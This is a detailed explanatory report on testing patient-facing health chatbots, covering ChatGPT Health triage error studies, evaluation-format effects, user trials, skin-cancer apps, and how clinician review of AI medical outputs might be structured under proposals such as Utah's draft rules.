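ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the urgency scale. It got 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies right, although the paper's abstract prints these figures beside the word "failures". In most of its 83 errors on non-urgent cases, it advised a scheduled doctor's visit, which was one level too high, and it never sent anyone to an emergency department. In all 33 errors on emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

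The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies rests on four vignettes about just two patients. One is a man with asthma who has used his inhaler four times without relief. The other has type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Of the 33 errors, 28 were in the asthma case. ChatGPT Health identified the man's slightly raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that his breathing was failing, but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. The other five errors were all in the version of the diabetes case that included lab results, and in one explanation ChatGPT Health called the patient's potassium and creatinine reassuring.

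Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. None of its 128 responses under-triaged the case. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure is the miss rate for emergencies in general, because neither set of cases was sampled from the emergencies users bring to a chatbot.

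One of the journal's reviewers made a similar point in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), and added that the product didn't undergo 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affected its output. If the 64 emergency responses were independent, the true miss rate for such cases could be anywhere from about 39% to 64%. Because the responses came from 16 near-copies of each vignette, the uncertainty is much larger.

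Results were more favourable in borderline cases, where physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of care. Only 3 of 480 responses in these cases fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. Recommendations shifted more often with a misleading remark (13.3% of the time) than without one (3.3%), but nearly all stayed within the acceptable range. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but they could not rule one out. Their data were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

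The results on suicide were worse, and they don't depend on how anyone graded urgency. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal lab results. In a follow-up test of seven scenarios, each in two versions, the banner appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes, and for one of the six in which the patient had a method in mind. Normal lab results don't change whether someone needs a crisis line, but a user who connects her medical records may bring many of them into the conversation. A service should therefore test its alerts both with and without connected records.

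### OpenAI's reply and a re-run with newer models

OpenAI objected to the study's method, and its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and Gizmodo reported its argument that such questions can change the assessment of risk. OpenAI also told Medical Economics that only a limited number of people had access, but this point no longer applies because it began opening the feature to US adults in July. The point about conversation is stronger, because Ramaswamy's prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters, barred clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message.

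In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much those rules matter. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed the wording and answer format but kept the medical facts the same. On the four emergency vignettes, the miss rate varied threefold.

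| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

The models' free-text answers help explain the difference. For the diabetic patient without lab results, they typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Two of the six models also scored the free-text answers and often recorded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

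The effect can also go the other way. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the team had written, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Both of Anthropic's models were right every time in both formats.

OpenAI is therefore right that the format shapes the result, and the 52% figure can't be taken as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. But free text did not solve the problem in Ramaswamy's own cases. In most runs, the models still placed the asthma patient whose case included no measurements below emergency level, whatever the format. The physician who checked a sample of the answers doubted that this patient needed an emergency department, and considered 20 of the 23 sampled answers safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly, not through ChatGPT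 Health, so their results can't show that the product is safe either.

About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. Such advice works well for a patient who has a ketone meter and uses it, but it may work badly for one who stops reading at "be seen today" and waits for the clinic to open. A test that ends with the model's first answer can't show which of these happens.

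Newer models have also missed fewer emergencies in other tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These cases were different from Ramaswamy's, so the gap between 52% and 8% doesn't show how much the models have improved.

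The mix of cases can also inflate a model's accuracy score. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half the vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%.

A chatbot's stated confidence does not identify its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence each time. Amazon says its Health AI hands uncertain cases to a human. A service that does this would not have passed on any of these 23 cases if it relied on the chatbot's stated confidence to judge uncertainty.

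### What goes wrong when people do the asking

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two everyday scenarios. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Three groups each consulted a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

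| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

In their final answers, participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

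The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own and 69% in conversation, and participants then passed on about half of that. Much of the drop from 95% to 69% came from missing information. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants gave only part of the story in their first message, and only seven of those mentioned further symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The woman with high potassium would do the same if she asked only about bananas without mentioning her tablets.

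The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one got the right advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

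Bean and colleagues collected their data on the three models between August and October 2024, and several generations of models have appeared since. Newer models may lose less at the first step because they ask users for more information. In Fraile Navarro's re-run, 37% of free-text answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Better medical knowledge would help less at the second step, where the right answer was already on the screen. The models identified the right level of care 56% of the time on average, which also limited how well participants could do by following them. That accuracy may well have improved. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each. Real patients have more reason to think hard about the answer, but they may also be in pain or panicking.

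Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a more favourable experiment, by Sayres and colleagues, in which AI helped consumers identify skin conditions more accurately and raised the share who felt confident from 41.2% to 62.3%. Their understanding of what to do next did not improve. A person who correctly recognises a rash but still doesn't know whether to see a doctor is not much safer, and her extra confidence could make her less likely to ask.

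Developers often replace human testers with a second language model that plays the patient, which is far cheaper. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, well above the human result, and their scores on each scenario showed no relationship to how hard real people found it. Simulated patients can still expose major faults, but a service that relied on them would have missed the study's main finding.

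### Skin apps and the follow-up of real users

Users of skin cancer photo apps supply a picture of the lesion. Researchers at Northwestern University tested ten of these apps on 193 patients, each with one lesion that a laboratory had diagnosed from tissue, and published the results on 1 December. They set thresholds of at least 90% for sensitivity (the share of cancers and precancers that an app flags) and 80% for specificity (the share of harmless lesions that it correctly clears). According to HealthDay's *Mobile Apps Rarely Meet Thresholds for Identifying Skin Lesions* (2026), sensitivity ranged from 42.2% to 96.4% and specificity from 0% to 80%. Two apps met the sensitivity threshold, one met the specificity threshold, and none met both.

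Two of the apps flagged every melanoma, but they also flagged about 86% of the lesions that were not melanoma. At least one other app flagged no melanomas.

Skin AI can do much better in other conditions. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports 93.7% sensitivity for melanoma in a prospective study of DERM+, but this medical device analysed images from a dermatoscope, a specialist magnifier. *Algorithm based smartphone apps for assessment of the risk of skin cancer* (Freeman, 2020) criticised earlier app studies for using photographs taken by experts instead of users. Makers have to test an app on blurred pictures taken in dim bathrooms to know how it performs on them.

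A Dutch trial randomly gave about half of just over 19,000 insured adults free access to the SkinVision app and followed both groups for a year to see what happened to them. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that 0.26% of the app group were diagnosed with melanoma, compared with 0.31% of the control group. For any skin cancer, the figures were 2.66% and 2.27%. Chance could explain both differences. But visits for harmless lesions rose from 2.6% to 3.9%, or about 13 more per 1,000 people.

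The trial's disappointing result is more credible because SkinVision supported the trial, but it doesn't prove the app useless. Groups of equal size would have had only 25 to 30 melanomas each. The invitation may also have prompted people in the control group to have their moles checked, since participants were almost three times as likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or precancer as people who ignored the invitation.

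There is less follow-up evidence on chatbots. The four studies of patient-facing triage tools in the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* all examined programs that follow fixed rules. Google's AMIE study had encouraging results, but they apply only to supervised use because a physician watched all 98 patients' chats. Usage logs provide larger samples. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* draws on 116,890 completed sessions with Symptomate, a public triage website with both a questionnaire and a chatbot. The logs record the site's advice and what users said they would do next, but researchers can't tell whether the advice was right without knowing what illness each person turned out to have.

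### Why a vignette rate is not a forecast

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 1% of them have a true emergency. If it under-triages 52% of those 100 people, it misses 52 emergencies and catches 48. If it also over-triages 10% of the other 9,900 (an invented rate), it sends 990 people for more urgent care than they need. Of the 1,038 people sent for more urgent care, only 48, or about one in 22, would have an emergency. Because emergencies are so rare among users, even a modest over-triage rate produces many more false alarms than true ones.

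The total depends heavily on the share of emergencies. If that share were 0.1%, the same chatbot would miss about five people and needlessly alarm 999 others. A vignette study can't measure this share, because the researchers decide how many emergencies to include. One of Ramaswamy's reviewers thought that people in a true emergency would more often call an ambulance than open an app. The researchers replied that some will use the app anyway, since it is available day and night and accepts urgent questions.

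The number of people missed also depends on the kind of emergency. Suppose 70 of the 100 emergencies were textbook cases like those that ChatGPT Health always recognised, and 30 were as hard as the asthma and diabetes cases. It would then miss about 16 people instead of 52. But outcomes could also be worse than in the test, because real users leave out facts that vignettes contain, and some who get the right advice don't follow it.

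A missed emergency also doesn't always mean that the chatbot caused the delay. Some of the 52 people would have stayed at home without it, as Bean's control group tended to underestimate urgency too. The chatbot's harm and benefit depend on how many people it dissuades from seeking care and how many it persuades to go, which can only be counted by comparing users with people who didn't use it. The possibility that people would do no better without a chatbot is a real argument for launching an imperfect service, particularly for users with no doctor to call, but a company that makes this argument should have the comparison to support it.

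Most of the over-triage in Ramaswamy's study was advice to book a routine appointment that the patient didn't need, which costs much less than an unnecessary ambulance. A service should therefore count errors by how many triage levels they are off and in which direction, rather than report a single accuracy figure.

### A test plan before launch

Testing a service that explains blood results should start with a list of the ways it could hurt someone, such as telling a user with a dangerous potassium level to wait. Clinicians should then write cases for each danger and agree on the answers before anyone runs the model. The cases should include emergencies that depend on how a patient is getting worse, because ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies but missed ones like these. Each case needs a version with measurements and one without, and some should include a friend's false reassurance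 or leave out the user's drug list.

Real triage records can keep the mix of cases realistic. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes how researchers built cases from Germany's 116117 medical on-call service. Such records cover only people who contacted the service and store many details as broad categories, so clinicians still have to add rare emergencies by hand.

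Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend running matched versions of each test, in free text and with forced answers, and letting the model ask questions and receive scripted replies before anyone scores its advice. Software can do much of the scoring. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a framework for testing patient-facing triage tools, a language model scored each case seven times and the researchers kept the median. Repeated scoring shows whether the software is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong. Clinicians should therefore score a sample, including every case on which two scoring models disagree, without seeing the software's scores. In Fraile Navarro's re-run, the two models disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style answers.

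The number of cases follows from how low a miss rate the company wants to claim. If the model makes no errors on *n* independent cases, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly

3 ÷ *n*.

Testing 60 different emergencies without a miss supports a claim that the miss rate is under 5%, and testing 300 without a miss supports a claim of under 1%. One miss in 60 raises the upper limit to about 8%. Reworded copies of the same emergency don't count as independent cases. With only four emergency vignettes, even a perfect score would leave a true miss rate of up to 53% possible.

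Next, the company should recruit people who resemble its expected users and randomly give half of them the chatbot, while the others use whatever they normally would. The chatbot group should use the finished product, because details of the interface can themselves cause errors. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, a study of emergency department patients, suggests that a pain slider which started at its midpoint may have inflated over-triage. If 43% of people choose the right level of care without help, as in Bean's study, a trial needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 53%. A trial of that size would be smaller than Bean's and affordable for any company that expects millions of users.

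The company should write down its thresholds before it sees any results. Where to set them is a judgement about harm, but a reasonable set for the blood-result service might be:

- no misses on 300 emergency cases;
- over-triage to same-day or emergency care in no more than 10% of non-urgent cases;
- a crisis banner in every variant of every suicidal case;
- users who do better than the control group on the level of care, without under-triaging more often.

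The limit on over-triage prevents a company from passing the emergency test with a chatbot that alarms everyone, as two of the skin apps in effect did. If a service fails on one kind of case, the company can still launch it, provided the service can reliably recognise such cases and pass them to a person. A smaller test could be justified for a product that really does give only general information.

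A service that is safe on average can still be dangerous for some groups. The user trial should include enough older people, people with little health knowledge and people writing in a second language to report a separate result for each group. For race and sex, testers can give the model pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's race or sex and count how often the advice changes. This takes fewer cases than comparing two separate groups, but the pairs must still cover many different illnesses. Ramaswamy's team could not settle the question because they had only 16 to 19 under-triage errors in each group they compared.

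Developers need to repeat the test whenever they change the model, edit a prompt or change a setting, because any of these may unintentionally alter the medical advice. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician, and GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest figure in their paper. With the same instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 81.7% with extended reasoning on and 86.7% with it off.

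The full set of vignettes is easy enough to run after every change, while a new trial with users can wait for a new model or a redesigned conversation. Testers should compare the old and new versions case by case. If a new version corrects two of 300 emergencies but gets wrong six that the old version got right, accuracy falls by only 1.3 points. That drop could be mistaken for chance variation, even though six kinds of patient would now get the wrong advice. Clinicians should read those six answers before the company releases the update. Some cases should also stay hidden from the developers, who could otherwise tune the model to pass the test without making it safer for users.

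## Deciding which outputs a clinician must review, and when

Clinicians can't read every answer from a popular chatbot, and many answers don't need review. The service has to decide in advance which ones do, and whether users may see those answers before a clinician has reviewed them. It should decide separately for each kind of output, because a single chat can mix information, interpretation and clinical decisions. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, similarly argue that oversight should depend on what a system enables users to do, regardless of how its maker markets it.

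### Four questions to ask about each output

1. How bad is the worst error? The team should picture the most harmful answer the system could plausibly give, to the user it would hurt most. If the result is confusion or a wasted afternoon, nobody needs to review individual answers.
2. Can it be undone? Someone has to be able to correct the error before it does harm. That may leave months for a wrong answer about cholesterol, but only hours for one about potassium.
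3. Would the user notice? A wrong appointment time soon becomes obvious, while false reassurance doesn't. Liu and Liu consider this gap especially hazardous for the roughly 80 million Americans with limited health literacy.
4. How sure is the system? The team should use the error rate it measured on that kind of case. The chatbot's own confidence is a poor guide, as the psychiatric test described earlier showed.

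When an output's worst possible error is serious, a clinician should review it before release if the harm could come too quickly to correct or the user wouldn't notice the mistake. If the harm would be slow and visible, the clinician can review the output after release, as long as there is still time to correct the mistake. A low measured error rate can justify lighter review, but untested kinds of output should get heavier review. The team also has to consider what happens to the user while she waits, because delaying an answer can do harm too.

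Liu and Liu's list includes severity, speed and reversibility, and adds the number of people a service reaches. A fault in one answer in 10,000 might never appear in a small pilot, but it would reach 30,000 people a week if each of OpenAI's 300 million weekly health users asked one question. Liu and Liu call their framework partly anticipatory, so it is a reasoned but untested proposal.

### Applying the questions to a blood-result service

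The table applies the four questions to a service used by the woman with a potassium level of 5.6. The ratings are judgements, and a company's own test results could change them.

| Output | Worst error | Can it be undone? | Would she notice? | How sure is the system? | Suggested review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining what potassium is | Confusion | Yes | Often, by looking it up | Very sure on common terms | Sampled audit |
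| Interpreting her result | Missed kidney failure | For hours or days | Unlikely | Less sure if it lacks her drug list | Before release if the result is outside set limits or key facts are missing; otherwise after release |
| Advising how soon to get care | Death after a delay | Often not | Not if it reassured her | Least sure when signs of danger are subtle | Urgent advice goes out at once; risky reassurance waits for a clinician |
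| Wellness plan from wearable data | Worsening of an existing illness | Usually | Often, but gradually | Moderately sure, from partial data | Sampled audit; before release for users with listed conditions |
| Changing a medicine | Stroke or a dangerous heart rhythm | Sometimes not | Often too late | Depends on recent tests | Before release, every time |

Urgency advice is the hardest output to set a review rule for, because waiting for a clinician can itself cause a fatal delay. An instruction to go to the emergency department should therefore reach the user immediately. Wrongly telling users they can wait is more dangerous than wrongly sending them to emergency care, but messages telling users they can wait are far more common. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, the chatbot sent 1,038 people for more urgent care and told the other 8,962, including 52 with emergencies, that they could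 wait. Checking all 8,962 of those messages at two minutes each would take about 300 hours.

Clinicians can review fewer outputs by writing fixed rules that hold back reassurance in risky cases, such as any potassium result of 5.5 or more, until a clinician has checked it. If the rules held back a tenth of the reassurances (an invented share), the review would take about 30 hours. A user who is waiting should get a message telling her to seek care the same day unless a clinician tells her otherwise. This protects only users whose danger the rules detect, so the team should test the rules on the same emergencies it uses to test the chatbot.

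A wellness plan's advice to switch to a potassium-based salt substitute is reasonable for many people with high blood pressure, but it could be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A short list of conditions that trigger review, such as kidney disease, heart failure and pregnancy, would cover many such cases without requiring a doctor to check every step goal.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) describes several levels of AI autonomy for medicine changes in its report on a November 2025 workshop about blood pressure treatment. At Level 2, AI recommends a new dose and a clinician must approve it. At Level 3, AI tells the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm, and clinicians intervene only if a reading crosses a safety threshold. Randomised trials have found modest falls in blood pressure with tools up to Level 2. Level 3 is rare in practice, and PHTI calls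 Level 4, where AI starts and adjusts prescriptions alone, hypothetical. The evidence therefore supports having a clinician approve each change for now.

Although a renewal keeps the same drug and dose, the advocacy group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals often require judgement about overdue lab work, side effects or newly added medicines. For this woman, renewing her usual tablet could be as harmful as a wrong change. A service can also sort renewals by drug. August AI, a company with a new Utah pilot, plans to start with the lower-risk drugs on a list of about 148, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

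### Where the clinician can stand

| Position | Delay for the user | Clinician time | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of rules | None | Fixed, plus updates | Errors the authors foresaw | Cases nobody foresaw |
| Review before release | Minutes to days | Every output | Errors the reviewer catches | Facts missing from the record; errors the reviewer overlooks |
| Escalation only | None for most users | Flagged cases | Harm in cases the trigger recognises | Confident mistakes |
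| Review after release | None | Every output, or every output of one kind | Slow harm, and repeats of the same fault | Harm that comes before the review |
| Sampled audit | None | A small share of outputs | Common faults, for later users | Rare faults, and most people already affected |

Services already use most of these positions. In the Utah renewal pilot, physicians set the limits within which the software may act, according to PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff*. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several more. At K Health, an American virtual clinic, a chatbot takes the patient's history, but a physician reviews every prescription before it goes out. Alan, a telehealth company, assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot Mo.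 The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. This limits how long an error can go uncorrected, but a doctor must be available for every chat.

Sampling is much cheaper, and its weakness is easy to calculate. If auditors read a random share *s* of outputs, the chance that the first *k* users affected by a fault all go unchecked is

(1 − *s*)^*k*.

Under one published plan for the Utah pilot, described in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. At 10%, a physician would on average first see a fault in the tenth patient it affected, and there is about a 5% chance that none of the first 28 affected patients would be checked. A rarer fault takes longer to find but affects the same number of people on average before a physician sees it. Random sampling is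 therefore tolerable for minor faults, such as a clumsy definition of potassium, but not for a fault that renews the wrong tablet.

Escalation seems to be the best compromise, because clinicians see only the cases that need them. But it fails when the system does not detect the danger. ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, passes a question to nurse-midwives when it can't answer, so a question that it answers fluently but wrongly would not reach them. ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake when it discounted the asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide.

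At least some triggers should therefore work without the model's judgement. A fixed rule that sent every raised carbon dioxide reading to a clinician would have caught that asthma case whatever the model concluded. Users also need a way to ask for a person. Clinicians should audit a sample of the conversations that the system did not escalate, since nobody can tell from the number of escalations how many dangerous cases it missed.

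### Utah's draft definition of meaningful review

A company could advertise any of these positions as "human review", but Utah officials have proposed a much narrower meaning. The state's AI office notes in *Policy Work* that the rules of medical practice assume a licensed human does the work, and providers can't always tell which rules still fit. On 24 November 2026 the office posted draft language titled "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance", written with state representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session. The draft has no bill number, and the office calls it "not set in stone", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

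The draft divides clinical AI into three classes:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests diagnoses, but takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision".
- A directive system follows an approved written protocol and acts first, and a provider reviews the action afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system can prescribe, treat or make a diagnosis "without meaningful review".

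Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only inside Utah's regulatory sandbox, where a regulator suspends certain rules for a supervised trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy audits companies in the sandbox, and they must still follow every rule that their agreement does not adjust. Nonalgorithmic reports that, under the draft, no agreement could waive malpractice liability.

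For a review to be meaningful, a licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives it, and be free to alter or refuse it. Nonalgorithmic lists five arrangements that would not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs;
- checking an output after the patient has received it;
- confirming only that the system ran or that someone completed a form;
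- letting the output go ahead unless a clinician stops it;
- giving the clinician too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge each one.

Only one of the five positions in the table above, review before release, could satisfy this definition. Alan's 15-minute check would not meet it if the patient had already read the reply. A service could still use sampled audits, but they would not keep a prescribing system out of the sandbox. The last exclusion is the most demanding because it disqualifies a doctor who approves hundreds of renewals an hour, even though she formally sees each one. It will also be the hardest to enforce, since someone must decide how many outputs are too many, which depends on how many errors reviewers still catch at a given pace.

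The draft's effect on a general chatbot with no clinic behind it is less clear. Explaining a lab term is hardly a diagnosis, but telling a woman that her tablet caused her high potassium might be. A bill from the Iowa Legislature treats such products differently. Its "advisory AI" category includes systems that give suggestions directly to a user, who is expected to review them and decide what to do. This makes the patient the reviewer. She can reject the advice but usually lacks the knowledge to evaluate it, so this is a weak safeguard on the third of the four questions.

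### AMIE with a physician's approval

Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, built guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's medical chatbot designed to withhold individual medical advice until a physician approves it. The chatbot takes the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them, without revealing the list. A second AI program screens every reply for a diagnosis or personal recommendation and rewrites the reply if it finds one. At the end, g-AMIE summarises the patient's answers, asks the patient to correct the summary and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

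A third program then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. The physician sees both beside the full transcript, on a screen that ten doctors helped the team design. She can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She doesn't have to be present during the chat, so she can work through a queue of cases when she has time.

The researchers tested this with 60 invented scenarios. Actors played each patient three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care doctor. Like g-AMIE, the two human groups had to withhold advice and write up the case. More experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had taken the history, and independent physicians then rated the work.

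| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept individual advice out of the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first (scored by software) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters approved of the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

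g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs listed for each scenario, while the human groups asked about 40% and 52%. Its notes contained invented or misremembered details at about the same rate as theirs. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. A doctor who needs 60% of the time can handle 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as many patients. That would be a substantial gain for a clinic, but it is far too small for a service with millions of users.

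In 93.3% of g-AMIE scenarios, however, the reviewing doctors' edits did not improve the quality of the diagnoses, and in 21.7% they made it worse. Raters approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Interviews and a review of the edits showed that doctors did correct invented details, and that they made some other changes for purposes such as billing, which the raters may not have considered. Even so, the study is better evidence that physicians can work this way than that their review makes the answers safer.

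The study was also a simulation, and its comparison probably favored the AI. The clinicians had no training in text consultations where they had to withhold their opinion, which is an unusual way for doctors to work. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that their design likely underestimates clinicians. The time saving comes from a comparison with a different study rather than with another group in this one.

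What counts as advice is also hard to define. When an actor reported a blood pressure reading, g-AMIE asked for a more detailed log later and added "but for now, that's fine". A patient could easily take this as reassurance about her blood pressure. In earlier dialogues, three raters agreed only 80% of the time on whether a turn contained individual advice. Review also causes delay, and a patient who needs an ambulance can't wait for a doctor to reach her case in the queue, so a real service would need a separate route for emergencies.

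### What happened with real patients

The follow-up with real patients, the Beth Israel Deaconess study mentioned earlier, tested a different kind of oversight in which physicians watched every chat live and AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses in tentative terms. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) count 100 patients who completed a chat in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, slightly more than the 98 in press coverage. The supervisors could stop a chat if they saw a risk of self-harm or clinical harm, if the AI caused serious distress, or if the patient asked, but they never did. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, no stops in 100 chats is still compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

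AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Raters who did not know who had written each treatment plan found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and those of the patients' doctors, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. But clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. The supervisor also corrected any errors with the patient straight after the chat, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had gone uncorrected.

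In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) of Google write that such systems could give physicians back time with their patients. The study could not test this, because one clinician watched the chat and another saw the patient. A randomised study could compare AI-supported care with ordinary care directly, and Google is planning one across the US with the virtual care provider Included Health (*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*).

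### What review costs in access and money

Mandatory review can cancel much of the saving that makes these services attractive. A renewal in the Utah pilot costs $4, according to Dinsmore. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each request, the review alone costs $5. Participants in PHTI's workshop argued that people can't review every chatbot message, and that regulators should compare AI with the care patients actually get. Many patients get very little care. About 120 million US adults have high blood pressure, and only one in four has it under control.

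Some advocates suspect that doctors are also protecting their own trade. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a proposed model law, would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do in practice. The institute points out that nurse practitioners and telemedicine also advanced through supervised practice. *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes doctors who give safety reasons instead. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board but was speaking for himself, warned of "life and death reactions to medications". Doctors may well have a financial interest in mandatory review, but the risk of drug reactions is still real.

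Sorting outputs by risk answers much of the objection about cost. In an invented example, a service produces 10,000 outputs a day, and its rules send 450 of them to a clinician before release: all 100 medicine changes and 350 risky interpretations, reassurances and wellness plans. The other 9,550 reach users without delay, and auditors read 2% of them, or 191. At two minutes per output, the reviews and audits take about 21 hours of clinician time a day, compared with 333 hours for reviewing everything. The saving is worthwhile only if the rules select the outputs that most need review.

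Sorting outputs by risk still leaves the burden of review where AI might help most. Adjusting blood pressure tablets is risky enough to need review, but many untreated patients lack this care. PHTI's participants disagreed about whether to begin with lower-risk patients or those with the greatest need. In Utah's newer renewal pilot, clinicians review outputs before release at first and after release only in later phases, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). This is a reasonable compromise if the early phases produce evidence on harm as well as on how often doctors agree with the AI.

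A service can limit the harm from waiting for review by setting a deadline for each kind of output. A clinician might have to review a prescription renewal before the patient's tablets run out, and a reassuring message within an hour. When a deadline passes, the case should go to another clinician. Releasing the output automatically instead would leave patients unprotected on the busiest days, when reviewers are furthest behind.

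## Making clinician review catch errors

A clinician who reaches a case before its deadline can still approve a wrong answer. Suppose the service drafts a message to the woman with a potassium level of 5.6. It tells her that the result is slightly high, that cells bursting in the sample tube often cause this, and that she can repeat the test at her next appointment. The explanation is true, but the advice to wait could put her in hospital. The reviewing doctor approves the draft. He has 40 more in his queue, and her blood pressure tablets are listed on another screen.

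### How many errors get through

The number of harmful errors that get past reviewers depends on three quantities:

errors reaching users = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose clinicians review 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) contain a harmful error. Reviewers who detect 30% of the errors stop 60 and let 140 reach users, while reviewers who detect 80% stop 160 and let 40 through. At two minutes per output, the review takes about 333 clinician hours at either detection rate, so stopping each error takes about 5.6 hours at the lower rate and 2.1 hours at the higher one.

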